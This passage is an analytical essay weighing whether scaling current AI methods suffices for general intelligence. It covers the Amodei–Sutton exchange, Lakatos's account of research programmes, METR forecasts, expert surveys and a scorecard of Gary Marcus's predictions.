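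Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt was about tasks without a clear check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" that there was a way to get models to do them, because skills learned on checkable tasks already carried over substantially to others. Sutton said almost the opposite: "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He argued that when a model does generalise well, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did, since ordinary training only finds some solution to the problems the model has seen.

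Neither Sutton nor Amodei gave Patel experimental evidence. Sutton's statement is too strong, because networks have some bias towards simple solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games would be hard to explain without any transfer. But those games have definite rules and a way to win, so they don't test Amodei's claim about novels and missions to Mars. If a model practises only on problems with exact answers, its progress on them is weak evidence of how well it will do work that people judge by taste or long experience.

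### Learning that stops at release

Companies mostly finish reinforcement learning before customers get the model, and the weights (the parameters) then stay fixed. Sutton thinks this rules out much of what makes people useful. He says the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, including the habits of a particular client. Patel, who uses language models to choose clips from his interviews, says they do "a seven-out-of-ten job", but he can't help them improve over months as he could an employee.

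Amodei replied that a model can take in a million tokens in its prompt, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and learn from them while it works. A programmer may need six months to get to know a large codebase, while the model can just read it. Patel pointed out that code is unusual because most of what a newcomer has to learn is already written down. Amodei conceded that learning from the prompt is a little weaker and shorter-lived than a person's learning, but he thought it might be enough. He also thought there was a good chance of solving lasting learning within a year or two.

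Updating the weights while the network is in use would help the taxi firm, because the network could learn about the closed bridge from the first few hundred late rides. But Sutton notes that a network trained on something new often loses what it learned before, so after a month of detours the firm's estimates for the rest of the city might be worse.

### What is left of the sufficiency claim

The sufficiency claim is that scaling present methods is enough for general intelligence. If "present methods" means predicting human text, as it did for many people in 2020, the success of reinforcement learning counts against the claim, because companies needed more than text prediction to keep improving their models' reasoning. If Amodei remembers his 2017 document correctly, it already listed pursuing a goal for a reward, so he can fairly say that he hasn't changed his position. But the list must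 then stay fixed, because if every technique is counted as a present method once it works, no result could ever show that a further discovery was necessary.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that more compute keeps improving a model on tasks where it succeeds at least occasionally and there is a reliable way to tell success from failure. These tasks include much of mathematics and programming, though each improvement takes much more compute than the last. Extending the claim to general intelligence requires one of two assumptions, neither of which follows from the curves. Either skills carry over to work nobody can mark, as Amodei expects, or someone will find a way for models to keep learning while in use.

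The weaker claim also depends on things that compute does not provide. The taxi firm could build a simulated city and let its network practise on a hundred million rides, far more than its drivers will ever make. Somebody would still have to put the right streets into the simulation. If the main bridge were still open in the simulation after closing in the real city, the network would get better at driving in the city as it was before the closure.

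## Whether "dogma" is a fair description

Amodei's belief that skills will carry over to work nobody can grade goes further than his evidence. Scientists often hold such beliefs for years without anyone calling them dogmatic. Critics of scaling think the leading AI companies are doing something worse, and several have described it in religious terms.

### Who has called it a faith

Altman himself made the most quoted comparison with religion. In a November 2024 interview with the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he recalled that OpenAI's founders thought deep learning worked and got better with scale. He said that believing this would not stop took a "like, religious, level of belief". MacKenzie (2026) quotes the remark in *AI’s Scale* and adds that OpenAI's researchers later checked the belief against their own models, and reported in January 2020 that they saw no departure from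 the trend. Marcus printed a longer version of the remark at the time in *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, in which Altman compared the discovery to "a new square in the periodic table".

Altman was describing confidence that came before the evidence. Plenty of research begins that way, both successful and unsuccessful. The results were good, so his story doesn't show whether bad ones would have changed the founders' minds.

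Others soon used the comparison against him. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* said he praised scaling laws "as if they were a religion". The investor Michael Dempsey called his essay *The Bitter Religion* (2024), after Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", and used the phrase "doctrinal battle" in its subtitle. In the New York Times in September 2025, Marcus accused Altman, Amodei and many investors of putting "far too much faith" in an unproven hypothesis, as Mind Matters (2025) reported. The word "dogma" itself is rarer, but the blogger Shtef complains in *The Gospel of Scaling* that people have turned an empirical observation into "a fundamentalist dogma".

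### What would make it a dogma

A dogma, in the original sense, is a doctrine that a church requires its members to accept. Calling a belief about research a dogma makes three accusations: that no evidence would change the believers' minds, that they rely on authority instead of evidence others can check, and that anyone who disagrees is penalised.

The first accusation needs care, because good scientists don't abandon a theory at its first failure either. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, built an account of science around this fact in about 1970. He argued that the members of a research programme protect its core, and change some secondary assumption when a prediction fails. Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of those came true, and he called such a programme progressive. He called a programme degenerating if the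 changes only explained away failures.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's laws predicted it would be. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. Nobody could have told from Le Verrier's reasoning alone which of the two planets was real.

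### Whether evidence could count against it

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), by the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, answers its title question differently for two versions of the belief. The weak version is the prediction claim applied to loss. A flattening curve would easily refute it, but they note that the trend had continued as far as GPT-4. They call the weak version uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss only if it is related to ability.

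In the strong version of the claim, new abilities appear unexpectedly as a model's loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this unpredictability "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". Any new ability would confirm the prediction that larger models will surprise us, but the lack of one wouldn't refute it, because the next model may still have one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want believers to name the abilities in advance.

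This is a sound objection to the strong version as they define it, but some people have made more exact forecasts. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score, which it recorded before the model's training was complete, is one example. In March 2025 METR reported that its measure of task length had been doubling about every seven months. The best model it had tested then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed tasks of about an hour. At the same pace, the best model 13 months after that one's release would manage

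60 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 217 minutes,

or a little over three and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. The forecast was far too low, but it could have failed in the other direction, and a critic who expected a wall would have predicted that it would. Like Epoch's index, however, METR's trend is about dates and doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

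A more serious difficulty is that the thing to be scaled keeps changing. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren Millidge observes that the industry has been committed to "scaling" since GPT-3, but has moved its focus from parameters to compute, then to data and its quality, and finally to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He isn't surprised that the broad idea works, since it is hard to see how more of any of these could fail to help "if designed well". That condition can protect the idea from any result. Suppose the manager of the taxi firm says that more records always help if the engineers use them well. If records of ten million extra rides make no difference, the manager can say the engineers used them badly and go on believing that more records help.

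Lakatos would ask whether the changes produced new successes or, like the proposal of the planet Vulcan, only protected the theory from failure. In November 2024, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. The companies shifted their emphasis to reasoning models, and Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, suggested that this let them admit the problem and "save face". Epoch's index rose faster over the next 21 months than over the previous 21. On this evidence the programme was progressive, though its success depended on methods that many believers in scale had not mentioned in 2020.

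None of this guarantees that the next forecast will be right. DT Next calls the scaling curves "real and extraordinarily useful", but compares them with the proportions that engineers had used safely on smaller suspension bridges. When engineers built a longer, slimmer bridge, a moderate wind destroyed it within four months of opening.

The sufficiency claim does worst on this test because it usually comes with neither a date nor a fixed list of methods, so nothing can refute it. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have no body of past forecasts that have come due to check their methods against. Musk's forecast has since come due, and 2025 ended without AI smarter than any single human. That miss does not refute the claim that scale will eventually produce such AI, because that claim sets no date.

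### Believers who changed their minds

People who hold a dogma are not supposed to revise it, but the two men most closely associated with scale at OpenAI have both said that scale alone is not enough.

In a talk at Cambridge on 16 November 2023, Altman said that language models could still improve a great deal, but that he didn't think improving them would lead to AGI without another breakthrough. He doubted that a system trained to copy human text would discover new physics. Marcus, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, called Altman's remarks "the sweetest vindication of all".

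Altman made his most famous claims about scale after that date. His essay about learning "any distribution of data" came ten months later, and in January 2025 he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In early 2026 he said he would bet that someone could find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers" had been over LSTMs, and advised looking for a "mega breakthrough". LSTMs were the leading networks for text until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Marcus took Altman's remarks as a "significant retrenchment", and in March the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt repeated his reading in the headline *Sam Altman Concedes Scaling Alone Won't Reach AGI* (2026). At Stanford the same year, Altman was again defending the scaling of language models.

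Altman has gone back and forth rather than moving steadily from faith to doubt, or perhaps he has always believed both that scale works and that better designs would help. The comparison with transformers supports the second reading. A transformer handles all the words of a passage at once during training, while an LSTM takes them one after another, so companies could train transformers on far more text. An invention of that kind makes scaling more effective, but it would still be a basic discovery, so it counts against the sufficiency claim. Marcus also listed Musk's remark that his company xAI was "not built right" and Meta's delay of a model as signs that insiders were losing faith, but neither is plainly about scaling.

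Sutskever's change was clearer. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery". The next month he called data "the fossil fuel of AI", because companies had only one internet to use up. In a conversation with Patel in November 2025, he dated the age of scaling differently, from 2020 to 2025, after an age of research from 2012 to 2020, and said research had become decisive again. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. But he still expected the new research to use very big machines, and in 2024 he had said that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

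These revisions count against the first accusation, at least for the people who made them. They are weaker evidence about scale itself. Narayanan and colleagues point out that Sutskever had a reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI was raising money. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with much less capital than its rivals, and has to convince investors that this doesn't matter.

### Authority and money

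Anyone can check the prediction claim on small models. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's recipe for dividing compute, and outsiders then corrected DeepMind's formula. People do not usually test and correct beliefs they hold on authority.

According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Sara Hooker argues that the cost of computing has "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress", and that companies stopped publishing to protect their commercial advantage. Outsiders therefore often have to take companies' word for how the newest training runs of their largest models are going, as with Anthropic's private curves for reinforcement learning.

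Narayanan and colleagues think people should give less weight to what insiders say. They estimated that private knowledge put insiders at most a few months ahead, which matters little for a forecast three years out. Universities have technical expertise too, and the outcome also depends on business and politics. Insiders were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade, and they gain from optimism. These are good reasons to discount a prediction that comes without evidence, but not to expect the opposite. Narayanan and colleagues warned just as firmly against declaring that scaling is over.

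Critics often treat the companies' spending as a measure of their faith. MacKenzie cites Morgan Stanley's estimate of $2.9 trillion for data centres between 2025 and 2028, and Citigroup's estimate of $7.8 trillion for all AI investment between 2025 and 2030. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, attributes the companies' claims to this spending, saying they have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*).

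However, a company can spend this much without any faith in the claim. MacKenzie notes a widespread belief that the best model will take most of the market even if it is only slightly better. Suppose a company sees a one in five chance that another $100 billion of computing will win it a market worth $1 trillion. The expected return is $200 billion, so the company should spend the money even though it will probably lose it. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) similarly says that Meta has to scale up language models because its rivals do, whether or not the models lead to superintelligence.

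### Whether dissenters pay a price

Marcus says his campaign against scaling "nearly cost me my career" (Marcus, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*). He began it in March 2022 with the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In a 2025 essay for Fortune, he recalled that the field was "absolutely furious" with him. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI mocked him in public, as did LeCun, and by his account thousands of people on Twitter joined in.

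Public ridicule from the head of a leading company could well keep a young researcher quiet. It did not stop Marcus from testifying to the US Senate, writing for the New York Times or attracting more than 90,000 newsletter subscribers. His complaint about money is stronger. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he said that investors wanted to fund only language models and that there was "no oxygen left for anything else". That was an exaggeration even then, since Sutskever's company had already raised $1 billion, and LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that works on a different kind of system. But Sutskever and LeCun were famous before they dissented. An unknown researcher with an unfashionable idea and no access to large computers is in a much worse position, and Hooker's point about universities applies to that person.

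Many people in the field say they doubt that scaling will produce AGI, and few would admit this if the field punished doubt. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a US scientific society, published a survey of its community. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

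Press reports changed the wording of the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as a question about large language models, and TechSpot presented it as one about adding computing power and data to current models. The original phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader than either and could include reinforcement learning, so the original answer is more pessimistic than the reports suggest.

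The sample calls for more caution. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent in corporate research, and about 20 per cent were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and some topics drew few responses. Only 31 per cent, about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems, and the chapter on that topic warns that they selected themselves. The figure of 76 per cent may rest on a similarly small group. Many respondents also favoured older methods. Nearly 62 per cent of those who answered the relevant question thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit symbols by rules, as early AI programs did.

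In another large survey, conducted in 2023 and published in October 2025, experts estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median estimate was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. These estimates don't show what the experts thought of scaling, because they don't cover how such machines would come about.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that the gap between universities and companies arises because people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to take a job at a company betting on them. The companies could therefore be full of believers without anyone enforcing a doctrine. The survey suggests that the sufficiency claim was never the doctrine of the whole field, and by January 2026 Semafor was calling LeCun's doubts "more or less consensus".

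### The critics' own predictions

Critics should pass the same tests. Marcus has made more claims with dates attached than most critics, so he is the easiest to score. The table draws on the claims he listed from his March 2022 essay and on three warnings he gave later that year. A hallucination here is a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

| Date | Claim | Verdict in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
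| March 2022 | Scale is not everything | Right |
| March 2022 | Hallucinations and unreliability will persist | Right so far |
| March 2022 | Nobody has a serious way to make networks understand wholes from their parts | Undecided |
| March 2022 | Language models will not lead to AGI without a new paradigm | Undecided |
| March 2022 | Deep learning may be approaching a wall | Wrong so far |
| Late 2022 | The world may not have enough data | Partly right |
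| Late 2022 | The world may not have enough computing power | Wrong so far |
| Late 2022 | Some important tasks may not improve with scale | Wrong about his main example |

The warning about computing power cited a draft paper that Marcus was contributing to. The paper estimated that scaling up to master the BIG-Bench tasks would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022, or about 1,000 terawatt-hours. No training run has used anything close to that, yet by early 2025 models were doing so well on the hardest part of BIG-Bench that researchers at Google DeepMind replaced it.

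Marcus's main example of a task that might not scale was understanding implied meaning. If someone asks whether you left fingerprints and you answer that you wore gloves, you mean no. The best model in 2022 got 80.6 per cent of such questions right, and Marcus thought a ceiling on this task "might spell game over for scaling". A later version of the same study found that GPT-4, when it reasoned step by step, did about as well as people.

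The warning about data was more accurate. Companies did run short of good text, though reinforcement learning and machine-generated examples have so far made up for the shortage.

Many of these claims contain the word "may" or "might", so strictly speaking no result could refute them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to unnamed abilities also applies here, since a predicted limit is just as hard to test if nobody says where it is. Marcus's preferred alternative, systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, is also flexible. Companies now let language models run programs and check proofs in Lean, and he can count their successes as evidence for his view, but believers in scale count them as evidence for theirs too.

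Marcus has sometimes been more exact. In 2014 he proposed a test in which an AI watches a new film and explains why the characters act as they do, or why a line is funny. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task was to follow a new film in this way. A month later, in a reply to Altman, he admitted that it was "anybody's guess what happens next".

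LeCun's record is mixed too. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because everyone knows this but no text explains it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. His broader view, that scaling up these models will not produce human-level intelligence, has not been settled.

Altman told a Stanford audience that such critics tie their identity to a position and can't let it go when the data prove them wrong, according to The Decoder. Marcus has made the same main argument since 1998, when he trained small networks to copy even numbers written in binary. Every such number ends in 0, so the networks never saw a final 1 in training, and they failed on odd numbers. Marcus's consistency is not a fault if his argument is right, and distribution shift remains a real problem.

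The charge fits Altman equally well, since his company depends on scale. Hooker welcomes the idea that compute is becoming less reliable, because it makes computer scientists' work "interesting again". Such motives are a reason to check either side's claims carefully, but they can't show that a claim is false.

Being willing to name a result that would prove one wrong is a better sign of an open mind. Altman came close in February 2026, when he told students that those in their second year would "graduate into a world with AGI in it" (The Stanford Daily). Those students should finish in 2028, within months of the end of Marcus's bet. The bet has a list of tasks and a panel of judges, but Altman's prediction is harder to test because it depends on "AGI", a term he calls weakly defined.
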